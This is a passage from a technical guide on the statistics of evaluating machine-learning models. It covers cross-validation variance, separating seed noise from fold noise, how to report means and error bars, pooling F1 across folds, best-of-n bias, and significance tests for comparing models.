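Estimators built from squares and products of the errors can't separate the variance of the cross-validation mean from μ², the square of the expected error. Let v be the variance of a single error, g the covariance of two errors from the same fold, and h the covariance of two errors from different folds. The average squared error estimates v + μ². The average product of two errors estimates g + μ² if the examples come from the same fold, and h + μ² if they come from different folds. The variance of the mean is a weighted sum of v, g and h with weights that add up to 1, so the same weighted sum of the three averages estimates that variance plus μ². Subtracting the square of the cross-validation mean leaves an expected value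 of zero, because the expected value of that square is also the variance plus μ².

The variance can still be estimated. An estimator can be slightly biased and still useful, or unbiased for a narrower class of data. Eve and colleagues estimate τ without bias by repeating the whole procedure on fresh data sets, which takes far more labelled data than most studies have. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) describes another exception, in which the average covers every possible choice of training set and an unbiased estimator of its variance exists in some cases. But even 100 examples allow about 10²⁹ different training sets of 50, which is too many to train on.

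### The noise that more seeds leave behind

Eve and colleagues measured how much noise repeated splitting removes. They ran many small experiments on samples from large data sets and kept most of the remaining examples as a reserve. A model's score on the reserve is close to its true performance, so the difference between its test and reserve scores is almost entirely sampling noise.

On a fixed split, this noise has two parts. One part, A₁, comes from which examples are in the test set, and every seed shares it. The other, A₂, comes from which of those examples a particular run gets wrong. Averaging over K seeds leaves a variance of

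A₁ + A₂/K

No number of seeds removes A₁. For a method with no random choices, A₂ is zero and repeated runs achieve nothing.

Eve and colleagues express the reduction in noise as a "sample gain". A gain of 5 means that the average over K runs is as precise as one run with a test set five times as large. They compared 20 seeds on one split with 20 new splits, using 1,000 simulated data sets with 100 training examples each. The task was to predict a number, so the results may not carry over exactly to text classification.

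| Method | Share of noise that changes with the seed | Gain, 20 seeds on one split | Gain, 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 0% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| ExtraTrees (an average of 200 decision trees) | 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Linear model on random features | 65% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Both schemes needed 20 training runs, but new splits reduced the standard deviation of the noise by a further factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

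For text, the researchers fine-tuned three models to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They used 1,000 reviews for training and validation and 250 for testing, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Model | Gain, 5 splits | Gain, 10 splits | Gain, 20 splits | 95% interval at 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 5.2 to 11.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of BERT) | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 7.9 to 16.7 |
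| Qwen3-0.6B (a small text generator) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 to 9.8 |

For BERT, using 20 splits reduced the noise as much as testing one run on about 1,850 reviews would have. The estimates are probably a little too high, because experiments of this size overstated the gain by 3 to 14 per cent on simulated data. The intervals in that simulation contained the reference value about 90 per cent of the time.

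The gains keep growing after five splits, although five test parts of 20 per cent are together as large as the whole data set. This happens when models trained on different splits make different mistakes on the same example. Eve and colleagues define the redundancy ω as the test fraction times the correlation between those mistakes, which leads to the approximation

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

If all the models miss the same examples, ω is 0.2 and 20 splits give a gain of 4.2. More splits cannot raise the gain above 5. Ridge regression came close to this ceiling in a larger simulation, with a gain of 4.8 after 200 splits. For BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on Yelp, ω ranged from 0.078 to 0.126, which predicts gains from 8.1 down to 5.9. The measured gains ranged from 11.1 down to 4.9. A developer can compute ω after three to five splits and stop early if it is close to the test fraction.

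The sample gain covers only sampling noise, because the calculation subtracts each model's true performance. It describes how closely the average score matches the true average performance of the K models the developer trained. Another data set could still produce better or worse models. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance left after the subtraction is typically ten to a thousand times smaller than τ. A gain of 11 therefore doesn't mean that the standard error for the method as a whole falls by a factor of √11.

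### Rare failures in the Yelp experiment

Using more splits can also change which model comes first. With 3,000 reviews for training and validation, BERT's mean accuracy on the 600,000 reserved reviews was 0.56 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa's (p = 0.037). Yet with a single split, BERT came first in only 24 per cent of the 50 repetitions, and with larger test sets it came first in at most 18 per cent.

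XLM-RoBERTa won most individual splits, but a few of its runs scored very badly and pulled its mean below BERT's. Such runs are usually absent from a single split but much more likely to appear among 20. BERT came first in 30 per cent of repetitions with five splits and in 56 per cent with 20 splits.

The rise from 24 to 56 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025), but 56 per cent is only slightly better than a coin toss. With 1,000 reviews, BERT led by 2.9 points, and single splits showed this lead in 68 per cent of repetitions. Using twenty splits raised this to 78 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. As when picking a seed, a developer who will check one model before deploying it may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa, even though BERT has the better average.

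### What repeated splitting costs, and where it stops helping

Eve and colleagues summarize their advice as "split repeatedly". Computing time grows in proportion to the number of splits. Their 1,000 Qwen3 runs took about nine hours on a fast graphics processor, or roughly half a minute each, not counting the time to score the reserve. At the same speed per text, one run on a million texts would take about nine hours, and 20 splits would take more than a week. Repeated splitting is therefore fastest on small data sets, which also have the noisiest test scores. The researchers also recommend keeping the share of each category equal across splits, which takes almost no extra work.

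More splits did not help when the researchers tested for a difference between two models within one study. They compared three image classifiers on scans of lymph nodes, using a t-test corrected for the dependence between splits. The reserve data had shown a real difference in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With 20 splits, the test never detected the difference in nine of those 14, and its best detection rate in any comparison was about 30 per cent. Adding splits cannot reduce the corrected variance below a floor set by the ratio of test to training examples, which was 0.25 here. The average scores were much more reliable than the test. At the two largest data sizes, averages over 20 splits ranked the weakest network below the other two every time.

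*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives different advice. It separates variance due to the sample of data from "split noise", which comes from assigning examples to splits at random. In k-fold cross-validation, every example is used once for testing and K − 1 times for training. With five random test sets of 20 per cent each, about 33 per cent of the examples are never tested and 26 per cent are tested more than once, so the score depends partly on which examples those are. The paper proves that k-fold cross-validation has the lowest possible variance, apart from terms that become negligible in large samples. Under further conditions, the best use of a fixed number of training runs is one cross-validation with as many folds as possible.

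The results of Eve and colleagues only partly fit this. For one image classifier, five-fold cross-validation had a gain of 6.3, compared with 3.5 for five random splits. After 20 runs, repeated five-fold cross-validation and random splits gave similar results for all three classifiers. But Eve and colleagues did not try a single 20-fold cross-validation, and O'Connell and Speiser exclude seed variation from their variance by fixing the seeds or averaging over them. It is therefore still unclear whether 20 folds or four rounds of five would be better for a fine-tuned text classifier, where seeds matter. If there is time for only five runs, ordinary folds are a better start than random splits.

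### What the average estimates, and how well its intervals work

A cross-validation average can be read as an estimate of the performance of the final model trained on all the data, of the K models in this run, or of the method over many data sets. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied the final model and the method. They proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the method's average error more precisely than it estimates the final model's error.

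Their proof implies that if two data sets have the same input values but separately drawn outcomes, cross-validation on the second is just as informative about the model trained on the first as cross-validation on the first itself. In simulations of logistic regression, a simple classifier, the cross-validation estimate did follow the final model's error, but only weakly.

Cross-validation also tends to overestimate error slightly, because each model trains on less data than the final one. In one simulation with 100 examples, ten-fold cross-validation gave an average estimated error of 30.4 per cent, while the true error of models trained on all the examples was 28.7 per cent.

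Bates and colleagues tested the usual confidence interval, which pools the errors on all N examples and treats them as independent. It uses only the term v/N, leaving out g and h. In a simulated classification task with 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, intervals meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10 per cent target. The problem shrinks with more data. In linear regression with 20 variables, coverage was poor until there were 400 examples.

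Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation as a remedy. The procedure holds out one fold, runs cross-validation on the rest, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The squared difference includes the held-out fold's sampling noise, so the procedure subtracts an estimate of that noise, then averages over all the folds and many random divisions of the data. In a simulation with 200 examples and 1,000 variables, the share of misses fell from 21 to 8 per cent. But one pass with ten folds takes 100 training runs, and they used 200 random divisions. That much training is practical for logistic regression but not for most fine-tuned models.

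The pooled interval can still be valid for a narrower claim about the average performance of the K models fitted in that run. As O'Connell and Speiser explain, Bayle and colleagues showed in 2020 that an interval based on the sample variance of the test errors is valid for this average when the sample is large and the method is stable. Stability means roughly that changing one training example has little effect on the model's errors. The interval may still be too narrow for a claim about the method or the final model.

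### Separating the fold part from the seed part

Running several seeds in every fold makes it possible to tell the two sources of variation apart. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on three folds with three seeds each, using new seeds in every fold, and gets these accuracies:

| Fold | Accuracy of the three runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 81, 82 | 81 | 1.0 |
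| 2 | 84, 85, 86 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 76, 77, 78 | 77 | 1.0 |

The overall mean is 81. Within each fold only the seed changes, so the seed part has a standard deviation of 1.0. The three fold means have a variance of (0² + 4² + 4²)/2 = 16. A little of this comes from the seeds, because each fold mean still contains a third of the seed variance. The fold part is therefore

√(16 − 1.0²/3) = 3.96, or about 4.0

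The squared deviations of the nine runs from their mean of 81 add up to 102, so the standard deviation is √(102/8) = 3.57. If the developer treats the runs as independent, the standard error is 3.57/√9 = 1.2. But there are only three folds, and runs in the same fold share their training and test examples, so they are not independent. The standard error calculated from the fold means is 4.0/√3 = 2.3, almost twice as large.

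The confidence intervals differ even more, because three means give a much less precise estimate of spread than nine independent scores would. The 95 per cent interval is 81 ± 2.7 when the nine runs are treated as independent and 81 ± 9.9 when it is calculated from the three fold means. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the folds are independent of one another.

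Extra seeds add little precision here. With S seeds per fold, the variance of the overall mean is

3.96²/3 + 1.0²/(3S)

if the folds are independent. The standard error is 2.36 with one seed per fold, 2.31 with three, and 2.29 with any very large number. Nine folds with one seed each would not reduce it to a third of its size either. Each test fold would be a third as large, so sampling noise would spread the fold scores further apart.

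Reusing the same three seeds in every fold shows whether a seed is consistently good. If the runs in the table are listed in seed order, the first seed is one point below the fold mean every time and the third is one point above. This effect does not average out over the folds, so the standard error rises slightly, to 2.4. New seeds for each fold are better if the aim is a precise mean.

If the developer had run only one seed per fold, they could not have separated the fold variance from the seed variance. Suppose the scores were 80, 86 and 77. Their standard deviation is 4.6, and its square estimates the sum of the two variances. The same scores could come from folds that differ greatly in difficulty and a perfectly stable training procedure, or from equally difficult folds and an unstable procedure.

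The political-polarity study probably can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the fold, since Xiao and colleagues appear to have run each fold once with its own seed. On the politicians' accounts, Complete PEM has a spread of 0.0169 without attention and 0.0026 with it. Either an unlucky seed or an unusual fold could have caused the larger spread. Running a second seed in every fold would have doubled the number of runs for the eight models to 80, but it would have shown whether a low score recurred in the same fold when the seed changed.

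## How to write the table of results

Most of the calculations so far need the number of runs, the meaning of the ± and the individual scores. The political-polarity study gives only one of these, the meaning of the ±.

### What the ± stands for

The figure after the ± can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95 per cent interval, as the earlier example of five runs with accuracies from 0.82 to 0.86 showed. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, mentions another common choice, the standard error from having a finite test set. The table gives all four for those five runs and for 20 runs with the same standard deviation. The last row assumes 1,000 test cases.

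| Meaning of ± | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over runs | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Standard error of one run's accuracy, from the test set | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The standard deviation is the best default because a reader who knows the number of independent runs can calculate the standard error and the confidence interval from it. With 20 runs, the standard deviation is about four and a half times the standard error, so confusing the two leads to serious misjudgements. In cross-validation, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds gives too small a standard error, so a paper that reports a standard error has to give its formula. The name also has to match the formula; Zhou and colleagues reported a standard deviation as "variance".

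A symmetric ± can also extend beyond the range of possible scores. BERT's accuracy on the politicians' accounts is 0.9963 ± 0.0034, and two standard deviations above that mean is 1.0031, but accuracy can't exceed 1. The lowest and highest scores would describe these runs better.

### Runs, divisor and decimals

The caption can give most of the remaining details in one sentence: "Accuracy, mean ± standard deviation (n − 1) over ten runs on one split; only the seed changed." For cross-validation with several seeds, the table should give the number of folds and the number of seeds separately. It could report the earlier example with three folds and three seeds as "81.0; three folds × three seeds; standard deviation 4.0 between folds and 1.0 between seeds". If it gave only "81.0 ± 3.6, nine runs", readers couldn't tell that there were only three folds.

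The divisor is easy to overlook because standard deviation functions set it by default. In the Python libraries NumPy and pandas, the defaults are n and n − 1 respectively, so two researchers can report different standard deviations for the same scores.

A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by roughly a third, so two significant digits are enough. The mean gets as many decimals as the standard deviation. The study's 0.9721 ± 0.0244 would become 0.972 ± 0.024, but the four decimals in 0.8586 ± 0.0006 are reasonable because the spread is small. Test set size also limits the number of useful decimals. With 400 test cases, a single run's accuracy moves in steps of 0.0025, so further decimals add no information.

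### When to show every run

The mean and standard deviation can hide very different results. Take these two invented sets of five runs:

| | Scores | Mean ± standard deviation | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.820, 0.830, 0.840, 0.850, 0.860 | 0.840 ± 0.016 | 0.840 | 0.820 to 0.860 |
| Model B | 0.812, 0.847, 0.847, 0.847, 0.847 | 0.840 ± 0.016 | 0.847 | 0.812 to 0.847 |

Model A's scores are evenly spread, while Model B's are very stable except for one bad run. With ten runs or fewer, the simplest remedy is to print every score, in an appendix if the table has no room. For a few dozen runs, a dot plot with one dot per run takes less space and still shows clusters and outliers.

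If there is room only for numbers and the scores are skewed, the median and range are more informative than the mean and standard deviation. However, the range grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with 100, so ranges can be compared only between models with the same number of runs.

Failed runs belong in the table too. A developer can choose the definition of failure, such as the most-common-class threshold, before looking at the scores. Suppose 18 of 20 runs average 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the other two score 0.50. The entry could read "0.770 ± 0.093 over all 20 runs; 2 failed; 0.800 ± 0.010 over the other 18". Someone who will train the model only once needs the figures for all 20 runs, while someone who can spot a failure and start again will find the figures for the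 18 more useful.

The table also needs a count of the runs that crashed before producing a score. By default, pandas skips missing values when it calculates a mean, so the average can leave out a crashed run without anyone deciding to drop it.

### F1 scores across folds

Accuracy comes out the same whether a developer averages it over equal folds or pools all the predictions and calculates it once. F1 usually does not. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give an example with 1,504 texts from a Reuters news collection, of which only 15 belong to the category of interest. They ran four-fold cross-validation with a linear classifier:

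| Fold | Texts in the category | Found | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| Pooled | 15 | 14 | 19 | 42% | 93% | 58% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69 per cent, while the pooled predictions give an F1 of 58 per cent. Some researchers average precision and recall over the folds and then compute F1 from those averages, which gives 73 per cent here.

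The gap comes from the way F1 weights the folds. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Pooling sums the numerators and denominators across folds, so each fold counts in proportion to its denominator. The denominators here are 6, 9, 21 and 12. Fold 3, which has by far the most false positives, gets 21/48, or 44 per cent, of the weight in the pooled score, but only a quarter in the simple average.

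Folds in which the classifier never predicts the category are also a problem, because their precision is 0/0. In another example from Forman and Scholz, each of four folds has four positive texts, and the classifier finds 2, 0, 4 and 4 of them with no false positives. The pooled F1 is 77 per cent. The average F1 across folds is 67 per cent if the second fold counts as zero, and 89 per cent if the software skips it, because skipping leaves out the classifier's worst result.

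Forman and Scholz then simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with 1,000 cases and a classifier whose true F1 was known. Pooling was almost unbiased. When few cases were positive, averaging with zeros underestimated F1 and skipping folds overestimated it. They recommend pooling for F1. Their simulated classifier had the same true precision and recall in every fold, so the experiment covers sampling noise but not training variance. If the models differ from fold to fold, the pooled score measures their combined predictions, which may not match the F1 of a typical model.

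For the area under the ROC curve, Forman and Scholz recommend calculating the value for each fold and averaging the results, rather than pooling the scores from all folds. This measure is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Models from different folds may score on different scales, so pooling their scores can distort the ranking. In one example, the four folds averaged 92 per cent, but their pooled scores gave 80 per cent.

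A pooled F1 is a single score computed from the predictions of all folds, so it has no spread, and a good table lists each fold's F1 next to it. Xiao and colleagues report means and standard deviations over folds, which implies that they averaged the folds' scores. Pooling would hardly have changed their tweet-level scores, because each fold had about 127,000 test tweets, with many from each party.

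### Why the best run is not a typical run

The best of several runs estimates how well the luckiest run does. The best of n runs is below a score x only if all n are below it. For independent runs, the probability of this is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability for one run. If the scores are normally distributed, the best run lies this far above the mean on average:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
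|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

If a researcher runs one model with three seeds and an equally good model with ten, the second model's best run will score about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the first's on average.

The bonus from picking the best run is smaller if the researcher picks it by validation score and reports its test score. If the scores are normally distributed, the bonus is multiplied by the correlation between validation and test scores. With a correlation of 0.23, similar to the rank correlation that Reimers and Gurevych measured for one program, the run with the best validation score out of six would, on average, be only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean on the test.

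The table compares the best accuracy Xiao and colleagues got from six seeds on the politicians' tweets with the accuracy from their later cross-validation. The last column is the difference divided by the cross-validation standard deviation. Xiao and colleagues do not state whether they chose the best seed by validation or test score.

| Model | Best of six seeds | Cross-validation | Difference in standard deviations |
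|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-Gram | 0.7705 | 0.7700 ± 0.0026 | 0.2 |
| GloVe | 0.7438 | 0.7231 ± 0.0039 | 5.3 |
| BERT | 0.8595 | 0.8586 ± 0.0006 | 1.5 |
| BERTweet | 0.8399 | 0.8337 ± 0.0010 | 6.2 |
| Polarized PEM, no attention | 0.7681 | 0.7691 ± 0.0011 | −0.9 |
| Complete PEM, no attention | 0.7991 | 0.7955 ± 0.0009 | 4.0 |
| Polarized PEM | 0.8339 | 0.8338 ± 0.0007 | 0.1 |
| Complete PEM | 0.8338 | 0.8332 ± 0.0006 | 1.0 |

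Five of the eight differences are about as large as chance would produce, but BERTweet's is much larger. Its best score is about six standard deviations above its cross-validation mean, while the best of six runs should be only about 1.27 above. The standard deviation probably comes from only five runs. Even allowing for that, the chance of a best score this high is at most about 2 per cent if all the runs came from the same normal distribution. BERTweet is the most extreme of eight models, which makes one such result less surprising, but the best scores of GloVe and Complete PEM without attention are also at least four standard deviations above their means.

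BERTweet's high score has several possible explanations. The cross-validation runs may have understated the true spread, or the original split may have suited BERTweet unusually well. The software or the text preparation may have changed between the two experiments. One of the two figures could also be a typing error. The published information is not enough to determine which of these explains the score.

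The difference affects the ranking. In the best-of-six results, BERTweet beats Polarized PEM by 0.0060, but in cross-validation the two are level.

The gap is even larger for tweets from the unobserved accounts. BERT's best accuracy on them was 0.6541, about 28 standard deviations higher than the 0.6348 ± 0.0007 from cross-validation. The test tweets should have been the same in both experiments, so an easier test set probably doesn't explain the gap.

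Either the best-of-six table or the cross-validation table probably has accuracy and F1 swapped for two models. For Polarized PEM without attention, the best-of-six table gives an accuracy of 0.6066 and an F1 of 0.6244, while the cross-validation table gives 0.6245 and 0.6067. Complete PEM without attention shows the same pattern, with 0.6061 and 0.6258 in one table and 0.6259 and 0.6063 in the other. If the mistake is in the cross-validation table, the accuracies it lists for these two models on these tweets are really F1 scores.

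### What conferences ask for

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the main conferences on language technology, receives most submissions through ACL Rolling Review. The ACL Rolling Review checklist has a question on whether authors report descriptive statistics such as error bars and make clear whether each result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. Authors should also report the corresponding validation score for each test score, and the number of examples in each part of the data split. They can answer "no" if they give a reason, but those who systematically leave out explanations risk rejection without review.

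ACL Rolling Review also suggests reporting expected validation performance, which is the average best validation score after a given number of attempts. If the five scores from 0.82 to 0.86 were validation scores, drawing attempts from them with replacement would give an expected validation performance of 0.840 for one attempt, 0.848 for two and 0.856 for five. This shows readers how much of a high score came from trying repeatedly.

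NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has more detailed guidelines. Authors should name the sources of variation that their error bars cover, such as the split or the initial weights, explain how they calculated the bars, state their assumptions, and say whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. They may answer "no" to the question on error bars and explain why, for example because the bars would have taken too much computing. In a separate question on computing resources, authors report whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments did.

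*Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) dates the detailed wording on error bars to 2024. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reprints almost the same text. NeurIPS (2026) still requires every author to complete the checklist.

The guidelines advise authors to report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claim a 96 per cent interval if they have not checked that errors are normally distributed. This avoids a false claim, but readers may still read two standard errors as a 95 per cent interval. Even if scores are normally distributed, an interval of two standard errors either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only 88 per cent of the time with five runs, and 82 per cent with three.

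Neither of the current questions on error bars explicitly asks for the number of runs. The 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, asked for "the exact number of training and evaluation runs" as well as summary statistics.

Evidence on compliance comes mostly from authors' own checklist answers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and found that 62.7 per cent of all answers were "yes". Authors claimed to report summary statistics more often than manual checks had found in earlier papers, but the comparison may exaggerate the improvement because the later rates are self-reported. The paper cites a warning from NeurIPS 2019, where authors said code was available for 38.8 per cent of submissions, but the rate fell to 27.7 per cent when at least one reviewer checked.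 Submissions with "yes" to every question had lower acceptance rates than the general trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these answers were inaccurate.

Since 2025, ACL conferences have published accepted papers with their completed checklists (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of these checklists from EMNLP, a major ACL conference. In the main track, about 45 per cent of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. Questions on experiments received more "yes" answers and fewer poor explanations than most. Even so, in 50 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, authors said they had run no experiments and then answered "yes" to a question about them.

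Jinnath and Zhao judged explanations by length and did not check the authors' claims against the papers. The surveys therefore show how often authors say they report statistics, but not how often a reader could tell what a ± means.

### One row in full

The political-polarity table gives BERTweet's accuracy on the politicians' tweets as "0.8337 ± 0.0010". The table below lists everything Xiao and colleagues report about this result and marks in bold what they leave out. Printing each run's score would have filled five of the gaps: the number of runs, the divisor, the individual scores, the median and range, and any failures.

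| Item | BERTweet, politicians' tweets |
|---|---|
| Score | Accuracy, with each tweet counted as one case |
| Mean | 0.8337 |
| Figure after ± | 0.0010, the standard deviation |
| Divisor | **Not stated** (n or n − 1) |
| Number of runs | **Not stated** (probably five, one per fold) |
| What changed between runs | Seed, training tweets and test tweets |
| What stayed the same | Model settings |
| Split | Five random sets of tweets; 80% for training, 10% for validation, 10% for testing |
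| Test cases per run | About 127,000 |
| Scores of the individual runs | **Not stated** |
| Median and range | **Not stated** |
| Failed runs | **Not stated** |
| Validation accuracy | **Not stated** |
| Best of six seeds, from the separate experiment on one split | 0.8399 |
| How the researchers chose the best seed | **Not stated** (validation or test score) |

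## How to compare two models whose spreads overlap

BERT's accuracy on the politicians' accounts is 0.9963 ± 0.0034, and Complete PEM's is 0.9915 ± 0.0026. The ranges overlap between 0.9929 and 0.9941. This overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, and the comparison is between two means, which vary less.

### Why overlapping ranges settle nothing

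Suppose two models have n independent runs each and the same spread s. Each mean then has a variance of s²/n, and the difference between them, d, has a variance of 2s²/n. Student's t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

t = d / (s√(2/n))

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the true means are equal. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05, which requires t to exceed a critical value of 2.776 for three runs per model, 2.306 for five and 2.101 for ten. The smallest significant difference, in multiples of s, is the critical value times √(2/n). The table compares it with the difference at which three kinds of range stop overlapping, also in multiples of s.

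| Runs per model | Smallest significant difference | ±1 standard deviation | ±1 standard error | 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.27 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

With ten runs per model, a difference can be significant even if the standard deviation ranges overlap by half their length. But with three runs, the difference is not significant when the ranges only just stop overlapping. Checking whether standard error bars overlap is too lenient a test, because the bars separate well before the difference is significant.

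Requiring two models' confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether the models differ. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap between confidence intervals*, compared this method with the standard significance test. Two 95 per cent intervals separate only when d, the difference between the models' mean scores, is larger than about 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two means. The standard test requires only d > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always a smaller threshold. Intervals that don't overlap therefore imply a significant difference, but when they do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

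*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for 95 per cent intervals on independent means. If the intervals just touch, p is about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p reaches 0.05. They can overlap even more when there are very few runs. With five runs per model, the limit is about 0.8 of an arm by the formula above.

Corotto, in *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, calls the usual overlap rule a myth because it doesn't hold for any conventional type of error bar. He recommends setting the length of the bars so that two of them separate exactly when the difference is significant. For two models with five runs each and the same standard deviation s, the smallest significant difference is 1.46s, so each arm would be half that, or 0.73s.

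All these rules assume that the two means are independent. But two models tested on the same folds usually score high or low on the same ones, and separate error bars can't show that.

### Which question each test answers

The right test depends on what the researcher wants to claim and which scores are available.

| Test | What it needs | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Several seeds per model on one split | Do the two training methods differ, on average over seeds, on this split? |
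| Paired t-test | Both models' scores on several independent data sets | Do the methods differ on average over data sets like these? |
| Corrected resampled t-test | Both models' scores on overlapping splits of one data set | Do the methods differ on average over new data sets from the same source? |
| McNemar's test or paired bootstrap | Two trained models' answers to the same test cases | Would one of these two models do better on new cases? |
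| Almost stochastic order | Many runs per model | Does one method score higher across nearly the whole range of its runs? |
| Bayesian comparison | Paired differences, and the smallest difference that matters | How likely is it that the difference is large enough to matter? |

### Several seeds on one split

Welch's test is a version of the t-test for models with different spreads:

t = d / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

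Its critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, which count roughly how many independent pieces of information went into the standard error:

ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ]

If one model's scores vary far more than the other's, ν falls towards that model's n − 1, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from its runs.

Mosbach and colleagues, for example, compared two recipes for fine-tuning BERT. On the grammar task CoLA, 25 seeds gave 45.6 ± 25.6 with the usual recipe and 62.1 ± 1.8 with the new one. The first range, 20.0 to 71.2, contains the second. Even so, the means differ by 16.5 with a standard error of 5.13, so t is 3.2 with about 24 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.004.

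The usual recipe had many failed runs, so its scores were far from normally distributed. With 25 runs, the mean is still close enough to normal for the test to be reasonably reliable. With five runs it might not be, and the number of failed runs would be more informative than the p-value.

A more serious objection is that the result holds only for this split. Even when two methods are equally good, any one split usually favors one of them slightly, and with enough seeds that difference will be significant under Welch's test.

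### Using paired differences

When both models run on the same splits, the researcher can subtract one score from the other on each split and analyse the differences. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores, the variance of a difference is

s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B

If two models' paired scores have the same standard deviation s and correlation r, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − r). A correlation of 0.8 reduces that variance to a fifth of what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. *Comparing Genomic Prediction Models by Means of Cross Validation* gives the same figure for models that predict traits from genes, and notes that using each model's own variability to compare them is surprisingly common.

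In this invented example, both models find the same folds difficult:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.820 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.840 | 0.0158 |
| Model B | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.832 | 0.0160 |
| Difference | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.0027 |

The two models' ranges overlap almost completely, and a test that ignores the pairing of folds gives t = 0.8. But Model A scores better than Model B on every fold. The paired test divides the mean difference by s_d/√5, where s_d is the standard deviation of the five per-fold differences, and gives t = 6.5.

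Pairing by seed is less useful because the same seed gives two different networks unrelated initial weights, so their scores are hardly correlated. The paired test then loses degrees of freedom without any gain in precision to make up for it. With five runs per model, its critical value is 2.776, compared with 2.306 for the unpaired test.

### Correcting for shared training data

The t of 6.5 is too large, because the five differences come from overlapping training sets and are not independent. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, pointed out that most tests in the machine-learning literature ignored the variability due to the choice of training set. Their correction adds the ratio of test to training examples to the usual 1/K:

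t = d̄ / √[ (1/K + n_test/n_train) × s_d² ]

Here d̄ is the mean of the K differences, and the extra term comes from assuming that the correlation between two splits equals the test fraction. The critical value comes from a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the ratio is 1/4, so the correction divides t by 1.5. In the example, t falls from 6.5 to 4.4, and p is about 0.012. For ten folds repeated 30 times, the correction divides t by 5.9. *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* describes correctR, a free software package that applies the correction to random splits, k-fold cross-validation and repeated cross-validation.

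Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often invalid tests produce false positives when comparing models. They made two copies of a data set, independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. The two models have the same expected performance, so any significant difference between them is a false positive. A valid test at the 5 per cent level should produce a false positive at most 5 per cent of the time.

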